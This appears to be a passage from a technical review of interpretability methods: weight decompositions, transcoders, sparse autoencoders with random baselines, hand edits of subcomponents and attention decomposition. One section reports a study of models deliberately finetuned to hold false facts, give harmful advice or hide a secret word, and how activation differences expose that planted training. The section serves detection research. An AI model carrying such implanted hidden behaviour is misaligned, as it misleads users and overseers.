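The loss of 2.72 with all subcomponents active is weak evidence for the decomposition. It shows that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights, but any pieces with the same sum would give the same loss. The loss of 2.94 is more informative because it is measured with only the roughly 205 subcomponents per position that a researcher would use to explain a prediction.

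The supposedly unneeded subcomponents still contribute something. The loss rises by 0.13 nats when random masks leave about half of each one in place on average, and by 0.23 nats when they are removed completely. Masks chosen by an adversary do far more damage, as described in the previous section. Also removing subcomponents with importance between 0 and 0.1 adds only 0.01 nats, so these matter little.

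The decomposed model also still depends on the original to select its subcomponents. The importance network needs activations from all 24 matrices before it can choose subcomponents for the first layer, so the original model has to process the text first. The network's choices could therefore carry some information about the original's prediction. The loss of 2.94 shows that the chosen subcomponents are nearly sufficient once this selection has been made.

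Hidden activations can also differ even when the predictions are similar. Under random masks, the mean squared error in these activations was 0.41. Bushnaq and colleagues trained another decomposition with an extra loss on the activations, which lowered the error only to 0.33. They don't aim for perfect agreement, because some of the activity may be noise from superposition that doesn't affect the output. It is reasonable not to reproduce noise, but the overall error doesn't separate noise from activity that the model uses.

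### Measuring the loss in training compute

A 0.23-nat rise in loss is hard to judge without knowing how much training it takes to reduce loss by that amount. Pretraining compute recovered is the percentage of the original model's training at which it had the same loss as the decomposed version. The four-layer model trained for 100,000 steps on 52 billion tokens, so a score of 11.8% means that the decomposed model predicts about as well as the original did after 11,800 steps, or roughly 6 billion tokens.

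The measure heavily penalises small increases in loss near the end of training, when the loss falls very slowly. With all the subcomponents on, the loss is only 0.01 nats higher than the original model's, but this difference corresponds to almost 18% of the training compute.

Bushnaq and colleagues found only one earlier result to compare with. Other researchers had passed the activations at one layer of GPT-4 through a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units, and the altered model recovered 10% of the pretraining compute. The parameter decomposition recovered 8–27%, depending on the masks, even though it replaced every layer. The 8–12% recovered by the important subcomponents is the closer comparison, because an autoencoder reconstructs activations from its active units alone. The 27% comes from random masks, which leave much of the unneeded material in place.

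Even this comparison is rough. The same rise in loss can correspond to very different amounts of compute in two models if one was still improving faster than the other. The four-layer model saw nearly 800 training tokens for each of its weights, so it had probably reached a very flat part of its loss curve, which would make its score look worse. The learning-rate schedule also matters, because a model partway through training usually predicts worse than one whose training was planned to end at that point. GPT-4 is also much larger and deeper than the four-layer model, so the two scores can't show how the parameter decomposition would perform on a model of GPT-4's size, or how an autoencoder at every layer would perform on the small one.

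### A comparison with transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the four-layer model. They replaced all four MLPs at once, left attention unchanged, and measured the rise in loss. The transcoders had dictionaries of about 4,000 or 32,000 features and were trained with limits of 8 to 64 active features.

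Active parts are hard to compare fairly because they differ in size. A per-layer transcoder feature has one vector for reading and one for writing, or 1,536 numbers in this model. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix has 3,840, as does a cross-layer transcoder feature in the first layer, which reads once and writes to all four layers. The researchers counted activity in three ways: active parts per module, active parts used for each MLP output, and total active parameters. VPD had a lower loss than either kind of transcoder for the same amount of activity on all three counts.

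However, the transcoders were trained to reproduce each MLP's output, while VPD was trained to preserve the model's final predictions, which are closer to what the test measures. VPD was also trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the transcoders. It is unclear how much the transcoders would have improved with more training.

To match the goals, Bushnaq and colleagues trained new transcoders to preserve the final predictions. Some received the original residual stream at every layer, and some received the stream as altered by earlier transcoders. For the per-layer version, they also trained some while replacing only one MLP at a time. They then tested the transcoders under conditions other than those used in training. The table shows the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders and VPD:

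| Training | Same conditions as in training | Different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders given the original stream | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 with the altered stream |
| Transcoders given the altered stream | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 with the original stream |
| Transcoders trained one at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 with all four in place |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer has a clear lead over per-layer transcoders. With the original stream as input, transcoders limited to 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for VPD. With the altered stream, the best transcoders matched the lower end of VPD's range. These VPD figures come from a separate evaluation that replaced only the MLPs. They are higher than VPD's 0.23-nat rise in the main test of all 24 matrices, so the two sets of results should not be combined.

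The transcoders were much more sensitive to a change in conditions. A rise of 2.9–3.5 nats in loss raises the model's perplexity from 15 to about 270–500. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

The likely cause is that transcoders trained together learn to compensate for one another. Suppose the first transcoder always leaves out 10% of a signal. The second can learn to add the missing amount, which improves the final prediction. If the second then receives the original stream, where nothing is missing, it adds too much. Its features describe both the MLP's computation and a correction for the first transcoder's error. Good whole-model performance can therefore come from cancelling errors as well as from describing each layer accurately.

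Bushnaq and colleagues give two reasons for VPD's stability. Its subcomponents are pieces of the original matrices and run through the original nonlinear functions, which leaves less room for the computation to differ from the original. VPD also masks a random selection of matrices at each training step, so it is trained on many mixtures of original and altered layers. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations. Transcoders trained with a random selection of MLPs replaced might also become more stable, and testing them would show how much of VPD's advantage comes from decomposing weights.

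### Two sparse matrices in place of one

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried another way of replacing every matrix. Sparse Weight Decomposition, or SWD, approximates each weight matrix W as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. The column determines which inputs the unit reads, and the row determines which outputs it writes to. Like a VPD subcomponent, each unit has rank one, but it connects to relatively few inputs and outputs. The method has no importance network to select different units for different text, so all the units run on every input. A researcher looks for a small circuit afterwards by scoring the units on a particular task.

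The output matrix of one MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 × 768 entries, or about 2.4 million. At 50% sparsity, SWD allows half that many nonzero entries across the two factors combined. With 768 units, that averages 1,536 connections per unit, compared with 3,840 for a unit with no zeros.

SWD chooses A and B to minimize the average squared difference between hW and hAB, where h is an input activation from sample text. This makes the approximation most accurate for activations that the model often produces. Yan and colleagues also fitted A and B to W alone. At 75% sparsity, this version was closer to the original weights (relative error 0.366, against 0.415 for SWD) but preserved the model's predictions less well.

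Replacing a single matrix in layer 8 of GPT-2 small had almost no effect. The loss rose by 0.0009 nats at 50% sparsity and 0.008 at 75%, after fitting on only 16,384 tokens. Yan and colleagues also trained VPD on this matrix, but with its usual objective it did not reach the same accuracy even after 1.6 billion tokens. It did when they trained it to reproduce the matrix's output, which agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that such a local loss helps.

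Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, which stores each layer's query, key and value weights in one matrix. The factors had 26.8 million nonzero numbers in place of 84.9 million weights. The loss was 3.90, a perplexity of about 49, so the small error from replacing one matrix was a poor predictor of the result for the whole model. Fine-tuning only the nonzero numbers lowered the loss to 3.44, a perplexity of about 31, and the units kept the same connections.

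### What fine-tuning changes

Before fine-tuning, each pair of factors approximates one of GPT-2's matrices. Fine-tuning trains the factors only to predict the next token in web text, not to match GPT-2's weights, activations or predictions. The factors can compensate for one another's errors, as the transcoders did. They can also adapt to the fine-tuning text, which came from the same collection as the test text and differs from the data GPT-2 learned from. Some of the drop from 3.90 to 3.44 may therefore be new learning rather than recovery of what GPT-2 did.

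Fine-tuning probably changed each number only slightly. The learning rate peaked at 0.0000005 and fell to zero over 2,000 steps, which should limit the change in any one number to roughly 0.0005. The fine-tuned model therefore likely retains much of the structure taken from GPT-2. But the combined effect of changing 26.8 million numbers was large enough to improve the loss by 0.46 nats.

The loss alone doesn't show whether the replacement still describes GPT-2. Yan and colleagues also trained a sparse model from scratch with almost exactly the same number of nonzero weights. It reached a loss of 3.45, nearly the same as the fine-tuned replacement, even though it isn't a decomposition of GPT-2.

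The two models also differed in their circuits. Their circuits needed broadly similar numbers of connections on two of the four tasks, choosing between numbers and choosing a pronoun. On the other two, completing code documentation and choosing the right name in a sentence, removing the selected units from the separately trained model barely hurt its performance or even improved it. Removing the selected units from the fine-tuned replacement reduced performance on all four tasks. Two models can therefore predict text equally well while computing their predictions differently, so a circuit found in the fine-tuned replacement is a hypothesis about GPT-2 that researchers still have to test.

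Yan and colleagues ran one test of this kind with a unit from a factorization of a single matrix without fine-tuning. They used the direction that the unit reads to edit GPT-2's original weights, so that the model would favor "down" over "left" more strongly after "The opposite of up is". The difference between the two scores rose by 0.216, from 3.26, with very little effect on seven unrelated prompts. When they used a randomly chosen unit to get a similar improvement, the side effects were larger. This is evidence that the original unit reads something fairly specific in the original model, though the researchers themselves chose the direction it wrote to.

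## Without a known answer, how can a right decomposition be told from a wrong one?

A replacement model can predict text well and still compute its predictions differently from the original, so researchers need other evidence that a decomposition is right. They check whether each part has a clear meaning, whether a second run finds the same parts, and whether changing a part has the expected effect. They can also try each test on a decomposition they know is wrong. If the wrong decomposition passes a test, passing that test is weak evidence that another one is right.

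### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues built partly random sparse autoencoders for this purpose. Each unit of an autoencoder has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In the Frozen Decoder version, the decoder vectors keep their random starting values while the rest of the autoencoder trains. In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, the decoder vectors can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In the Frozen Encoder version, the encoder vectors stay random, and training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

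The soft version came from observing an autoencoder during ordinary training. After 5% of training, it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder vectors were still close to their random starting values.

The researchers compared these versions with fully trained autoencoders on reconstruction and three standard tests. In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini reads up to 15 texts that strongly activate a unit and writes a short description of the unit. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini uses the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the unit. Half of them do, so random guessing scores 0.5.

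Sparse probing finds the unit that best indicates a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the property from that unit alone. Causal editing replaces some of the unit activations for one city with those for another. A good edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language spoken there as French. The score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

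The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active units, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline comparison is between the fully trained version and whichever partly random version scored best on each test. The best partly random version scored 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability (the Soft-Frozen version's score), 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single partly random version came this close on all three tests.

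The Soft-Frozen version is also less random than its name suggests. A decoder vector can have a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that these vectors have essentially no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but they can still have a high similarity with it. When the researchers raised the required similarity with the start to 0.95, which limits similarity with a direction at right angles to 0.31, the probing score fell slightly to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68.

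The interpretability and probing scores depend only on when a unit fires, and the encoder trains freely in both decoder versions, so the Frozen Encoder is the more informative comparison for these scores. Only about 30% of its units scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so that test distinguishes learned firing patterns from random ones. Probing distinguishes them less well, because the Frozen Encoder scored 0.64, more than halfway from guessing (0.5) to full training (0.72). With about 74,000 units to choose from, some will match almost any property by chance.

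Probing results were similar on layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, where the Soft-Frozen version scored 0.75 and the fully trained one 0.77. The editing test was not very informative there, because even the fully trained autoencoders barely improved on making no edit. They scored 0.53 and the partly random ones 0.48–0.52, while an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would miss the targeted fact and preserve all the others. The editing test had the same problem on layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B.

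Across both models, fully trained autoencoders scored significantly higher than the partly random versions in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, with three training runs of each kind. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and they did not run the comparison on transcoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three partly random versions and report the margin on each test.

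*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) proposes practical usefulness as a substitute for a known answer. It tests whether autoencoder features help classifiers detect concepts under difficult conditions, such as when examples are few or mislabelled. Korznikov and colleagues cite it as evidence that autoencoders generalize poorly across tasks. But a method can be useful without being a correct decomposition. For example, a classifier trained directly on activations can detect a concept without decomposing the model. A correct decomposition could also fail to improve on such a classifier when labelled examples are available.

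### Interpretable features in untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the autoencoder. An untrained transformer has learned nothing about language, so whatever an autoencoder finds in it can't be a learned computation. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions:

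| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training |
| Rerandomized | All weights, redrawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Rerandomized except embeddings | All weights except the embedding and unembedding |
| Control | The embedding of each token, drawn afresh every time the token occurs |

The control keeps the trained weights but destroys the connection between a token and its embedding, so no unit should have a consistent meaning.

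The language model Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of each unit, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the unit. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between the two versions was wider in the smallest model. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and randomized models.

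Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that text already has a sparse structure and a random network preserves it. If an input x is a combination Dz of a few features z, a random matrix W turns it into

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are present, but their directions are given by WD instead of D. An autoencoder can find these directions even though W is untrained. In a small example, the structure also remained after passing through a random MLP with a ReLU.

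The second explanation is that random networks make their inputs look sparser. The researchers passed random noise, which has no sparse features, through an untrained MLP. Autoencoders could represent the output almost as sparsely as when the input had sparse features. Word embeddings also became easier to represent sparsely after passing through an untrained MLP. The researchers did not determine which explanation matters more in a full transformer.

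Defenders of autoencoders replied that the scoring was at fault. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one participant quoted Leo Gao, who blamed the evaluation methods and expected features from random networks to be much worse. Another participant said that units that fire on only one token are the easiest to describe, because "activates on this token" predicts them perfectly. This participant checked three sample features from random models, and all were of this kind.

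The discussion also quoted a 2023 check in which Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable material, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training gives a model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

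Heap and colleagues reached a compatible result with a different measure. They calculated the entropy of each unit's activation across tokens, which is zero if all the activation falls on one token and three bits if it is spread evenly over eight. In trained models the entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

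Entropy can't replace the interpretability score, because it was also high in the control, and a unit that fires on many tokens for no reason has high entropy too. Units that fire on many different tokens and still have an accurate description are more informative. Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders learn something extra from trained models. They don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra, so the two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests.

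### Finding the odd one out

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the subcomponents of their four-layer model with intruder detection, an odd-one-out test that Cao and colleagues also used. If the texts on which a subcomponent is active have something in common, a language model should easily pick out the one on which it isn't active. This test doesn't depend on first writing a good description of the subcomponent, as the interpretability scores above do.

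The result depended on what counted as active. When the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1, VPD's scores improved drastically. They were competitive with those of transcoders trained the usual way, to reproduce each MLP's output, and better than those of transcoders trained to preserve the model's final predictions. The threshold is reasonable, since removing the subcomponents below it barely affects the loss. But the improvement also means that many of the weaker activations fit no clear pattern.

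VPD did better here than in Cao and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-2B, where it did no better than chance. The two tests differ in the model, how much of it the researchers decomposed, and probably how well they had tuned VPD, so comparing them can't show whether VPD's interpretability declines in larger models.

Intruder detection measures when a part is active, but not what it does. In VPD, the importance network determines when a subcomponent counts as active, so some of the coherence could come from that network rather than from the subcomponent's weights. Bushnaq and colleagues also report a more local measure, how strongly a subcomponent responds to the activations entering its matrix. A subcomponent can respond strongly and still have low importance if later layers suppress its effect.

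The lookup table from the discussion of unused parts, which has one component for each training text, might even pass this test. Excerpts from one text usually share a subject and style, so an excerpt from another text would often stand out, even though the component explains nothing about how the model works.

Written labels can also miss what activates a subcomponent. Bushnaq and colleagues had a language model label 10,000 subcomponents, using up to 30 examples for each. Two query subcomponents in the second layer tend to be active just after the first token of a sequence, whatever that token is. The labels missed this pattern, probably because the labeling model focused on meanings the words had in common.

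### Does a larger decomposition find more parts?

Another approach is to repeat the decomposition under different conditions, such as with a different number of units, and see what stays the same. When a dictionary grows, it often replaces a general unit with several narrower ones, a change researchers call feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary might have one unit for commas, while a larger one has separate units for commas in dates and commas in code. The narrower units can reconstruct activations more accurately without more units being active at a time. In the extreme case, a dictionary could have one unit for every training example.

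Feature splitting makes it hard to say how many parts a model has, because the answer depends on the size of the dictionary. A correct decomposition should stop using new units once it has found all the parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the capacity of their main decomposition, or about 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and the accuracy and sparsity of the decomposition hardly changed. (The earlier figure of 9,972 subcomponents in use comes from a different criterion.) With transcoders, the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, from about 4,000 to about 32,000.

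The growth alone doesn't prove that the transcoders were splitting features, because a larger dictionary can also contain rarer ones. To check, the researchers compared the output directions of parts in small and large decompositions and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. In the small per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of the units had more than one match in the large one, which suggests that those units had split. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

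The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD subcomponents tend not to closely resemble those from another run. In the comparison of random seeds described below, the average similarity between a subcomponent's writing direction and its best match was 0.48. If this is also typical of runs with different capacities, many subcomponents had no match above 0.5 and so could not have had two.

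The constant number of subcomponents is better evidence that the decomposition hasn't split general mechanisms into narrow copies. There is a reason to expect a constant number when subcomponents must be removable in any combination, because narrow copies left in place would interfere with one another. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in every model they decomposed, including toy models with known answers. The lookup table would fail this test because it would use extra capacity to store more texts.

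A constant count shows only that the number of parts available doesn't determine the number used, not that the parts are right. The sparsity penalty can also affect the count, as it did when SPD decomposed the toy model with 100 functions.

### Do different runs agree?

Training usually starts from random numbers, so researchers can also rerun a method with a different random seed and see whether it finds the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with five seeds per method. For each part in one run, they found the most similar part in another and averaged the cosine similarities. An average of 1 would mean every part had an exact counterpart.

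| Decomposition of the four-layer model | Average best similarity |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder trained on MLP outputs | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder trained on MLP outputs | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoder trained on final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder trained on final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
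| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| VPD before training, reading or writing directions | 0.13 |
| VPD before training, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

VPD's runs agree with each other far more than untrained ones do, but much less than transcoders trained in the usual way. The training goal seems to explain part of the difference between VPD and transcoders. A transcoder is usually trained to reproduce an MLP's output, which gives it a fixed target at every layer. If it only has to preserve the model's final prediction, which is VPD's goal, it can do so in many ways. When per-layer transcoders were trained with that goal, agreement between runs fell from 0.81 to 0.44.

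The figure for whole subcomponents is low partly because the similarity between two rank-one matrices equals the similarity of their reading directions times the similarity of their writing directions. Two similarities of about 0.5 therefore give about 0.25.

Two runs can also disagree when both are right. Suppose a mechanism copies a two-dimensional signal unchanged. One run could represent it with two rank-one pieces, one copying the horizontal part and the other the vertical part. Another run could use two diagonal directions. The pieces add up to the same matrix in both cases, but the best similarity between a piece from one run and a piece from the other is only 0.5. If this were the main reason for VPD's low agreement, grouping the pieces into complete mechanisms should raise agreement a great deal. Grouping raised it only from 0.28 to 0.32, although the researchers had not tuned the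 grouping carefully.

Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They suggest that many sets of parts may describe it equally faithfully, and that faithfulness matters more than agreement between runs. They may be right, but that would make the results harder to use. If a researcher finds a subcomponent for some behavior in one run, the average similarities don't show whether another run describes the same mechanism differently or finds a different mechanism.

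High agreement isn't enough either, because a method can repeat the same mistake with every seed. Singular value decomposition of the pentagon model's compressing matrix gives essentially the same directions every time, but it can find at most two of the five features. The transcoders' 0.81 therefore shows that training reliably finds similar units, but not that the model uses them.

### Changing the model by hand

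If a part does what its description suggests, changing it should have a predictable effect on the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ":D", aiming to make the model complete every emoticon as ":o", a surprised face. They could not just make "o" more likely after a colon, because colons have many other uses.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer, in the matrix leading out of the MLP neurons, that were active on the first character of an emoticon and hardly active elsewhere. They edited one of them. They kept its reading direction V and replaced its writing direction with one that raises the score of "o". For an incoming activation x, the edited piece contributes

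−α (V·x) û

where û is the unembedding direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because V·x is negative on emoticons. If V·x were −4 on an emoticon and α were 3, the edit would add 12û to the stream. On another token where V·x was −0.1, it would still add 0.3û. The edited model has no importance network to switch the piece off, so even a weak response can cause side effects.

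The edit made "o" more likely after the start of an emoticon, as intended. To judge the side effects, the researchers measured how much the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text where the subcomponent was unimportant. They compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. The LoRA training rewarded predicting "o" and penalized changes to the model's predictions on the surrounding text.

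With 10 training examples, LoRA gave a better balance of effect and side effects than the hand edit near emoticons, but not on text in general. With 947 examples, it did better on both. The hand edit needed no training on examples of the new behavior, which could be useful when labelled examples are hard to get. Here, though, the researchers used the subcomponent to find the examples for LoRA. They call the task cherry-picked, since they chose it because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

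The experiment is good evidence that V detects emoticons in the original model. It doesn't test the direction the subcomponent originally wrote, because the edit discarded it, so a decomposition with good detectors and wrong outputs could pass. A simple classifier trained to recognize emoticons could also supply a reading direction for the same kind of edit, without decomposing the model.

Removing a subcomponent from the original weights also tests its writing direction. In the bracket example from the discussion of unused parts, Bushnaq and colleagues also removed two MLP subcomponents that seemed to promote the closing angle bracket. The bracket's probability fell from 0.547 to 0.158 without the first, to 0.243 without the second, and to 0.046 without both. The model then gave more probability to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. It apparently still predicted that something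 had to close, but had lost information about which symbol to use. This specific change supports the description of the subcomponents better than a general loss of accuracy would.

Even successful edits don't identify a unique decomposition, because many directions overlap with the one a model uses, and changing any of them can have some of the desired effect. This may help explain why the Soft-Frozen autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues edited facts about cities as well as the fully trained ones did.

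### Planting an answer in a language model

Researchers can recover some ground truth by building models whose circuits are known. InterpBench, for example, is a collection of transformers, each trained so that its internal steps follow a specified circuit. Researchers can then score a decomposition method on whether it finds that circuit.

Researchers can't be sure which algorithm a model has learned when they train it in the ordinary way, which was a problem even in the toy model with 100 functions. They can know the answer by forcing a model to use a chosen algorithm, but that model may not resemble one that learned freely from text.

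Testing a method on a system that is already understood can still reveal that the method is poor. Researchers once applied standard neuroscience tools to the 6502, an early microprocessor whose design is fully known, and got plausible results that missed how the chip works. Success in such a test is harder to interpret, because the known answer may be unusually easy to find.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides evidence of this problem. It studies 33 language models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, that researchers had trained further on a narrow subject to give them a known peculiarity. Some had learned false facts, some gave harmful advice, and others gave hints about a secret word without revealing it.

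The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the planted subject. They averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across these texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. These averages alone contained a good deal of information about the extra training. When they scaled one up and added it to the model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its training material. For example, a model trained to express a love of cats wrote about coffee for cat lovers when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

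The researchers then gave the averages, translated into tokens and sample texts, to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

The likely cause is that all the extra training texts shared a subject, so the model learned to favor that subject everywhere. Removing the average difference from a model's activations made it worse at predicting the planted material and better at predicting unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the extra training mostly removed the bias, but the model then sometimes learned the planted behavior less well.

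A mechanism learned during ordinary training might not leave such a trace on unrelated text. Computing the averages also requires the original model, which most decomposition methods don't use, so the planted subject may be harder for those methods to find. But researchers can still use the averages as a simple baseline for any test of this kind. If an average over five token positions already reveals the planted subject, a decomposition that also finds it has passed an easy test.

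## Why is attention hard to decompose?

Induction heads are the one mechanism in attention research that comes close to a known answer. Researchers worked out how they function in very small transformers and later found them in large ones. An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Potter" followed "Harry" before and "Harry" appears again, the head raises the score of "Potter" as the next word.

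The mechanism works like the toy circuit that Christensen and Smith decomposed, but it handles any repeated token. A previous-token head in one layer records at the position of "Potter" that "Harry" came before it, and the induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to "Potter" and copy it. Elhage and colleagues found this pair of heads in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones.

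In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) searched for induction heads in 34 transformers. Tracing the weights was too complicated in large models with MLPs, so they defined an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, just as the model became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads greatly reduced this ability in small models. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most of this ability was correlational.

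Later work found the same behavior in much larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured how much attention each head in Llama-3-8B gives to the token an induction head would attend to. About 3% of the model's 1,024 heads averaged 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98.

Attention heads in large models also match tokens that aren't identical. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" and raises the score of another line break. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The copying step works as it does in the toy model, but explaining one of these heads requires finding out what it matches.

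### Heads are unreliable units

Some attention heads do several unrelated things. Luger and colleagues studied a head that earlier research had linked to counting the characters in a line. To do this, the head attends from one line break to the previous one. It also attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model reads as two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". A study limited to line breaks would have missed the other two behaviors. The description "connects the two halves of a year" is also incomplete, because the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

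A model can also spread one computation over several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement for each attention layer, called Lorsa, made of thousands of narrow heads. About a quarter of these drew on several of the original heads. One narrow head performs induction only for the word "you", a computation that two heads share almost equally in the original Pythia-160M model.

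*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) tested whether single heads are the right units by training features that move information between positions, both with and without restricting each feature to one head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Any restriction is likely to make a fit worse, but the restricted features also connected seemingly unrelated tokens more often, which suggests that single heads were the wrong units.

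Luger and colleagues nevertheless wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. They wanted a behavior that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several heads are viewed together. The "you" example doesn't qualify, because both original heads are recognizable induction heads. There is good evidence that computations are spread across heads, but less evidence that this makes them hard to interpret in any one head.

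### Most dictionary methods take the attention pattern as given

A transcoder reads and writes at a single position, so it can't explain how information moves between positions. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed, so they can show that information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the first token.

Researchers have tried several ways of adding attention to dictionary methods:

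| Method | What its features describe | Source of the attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders with fixed attention | MLP computations | The original model |
| Sparse autoencoder on attention outputs | The information that arrives | The original model |
| Multi-token transcoder (Jermyn and colleagues) | The information that moves, and between which tokens | A weighted mix of the original heads' patterns |
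| Lorsa (He and colleagues) | The information that moves, and between which tokens | Newly trained query and key matrices |

Only Lorsa learns its own attention patterns, but its narrow heads aren't fully independent. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replace the 12 heads in a layer, and each group of 64 shares one set of query and key weights. He et al. tried to simplify the query and key circuits by reducing the number of dimensions, but performance dropped significantly. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa with transcoders, so attention appears as separate nodes.

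### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added an explanation of the attention patterns to attribution graphs. If a sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at the current position and at an earlier one as sums of feature directions f, with activations a and b, a head's attention score (the dot product of query and key, before the softmax) becomes

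Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (W_Q fᵢ)·(W_K fⱼ)

plus terms for the biases and the autoencoder's errors. Each term shows how much one feature at the current position and one at the earlier position contribute to the score. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph. Chains of heads across several layers would have made this impractical, so they placed autoencoders at every layer, which limits each connection to one layer of attention.

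Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph showed only that information came from the first "Sally". The new analysis showed that the relevant heads attend more to names, especially names of aunts or uncles. Removing the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict common names for aunts instead.

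So many heads had to be changed probably because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. With the attention of all the other heads held fixed, changing fewer than half as many had the same effect.

On another prompt, the features alone didn't explain the answer. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" influence both answers, but through different attention heads. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another set does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

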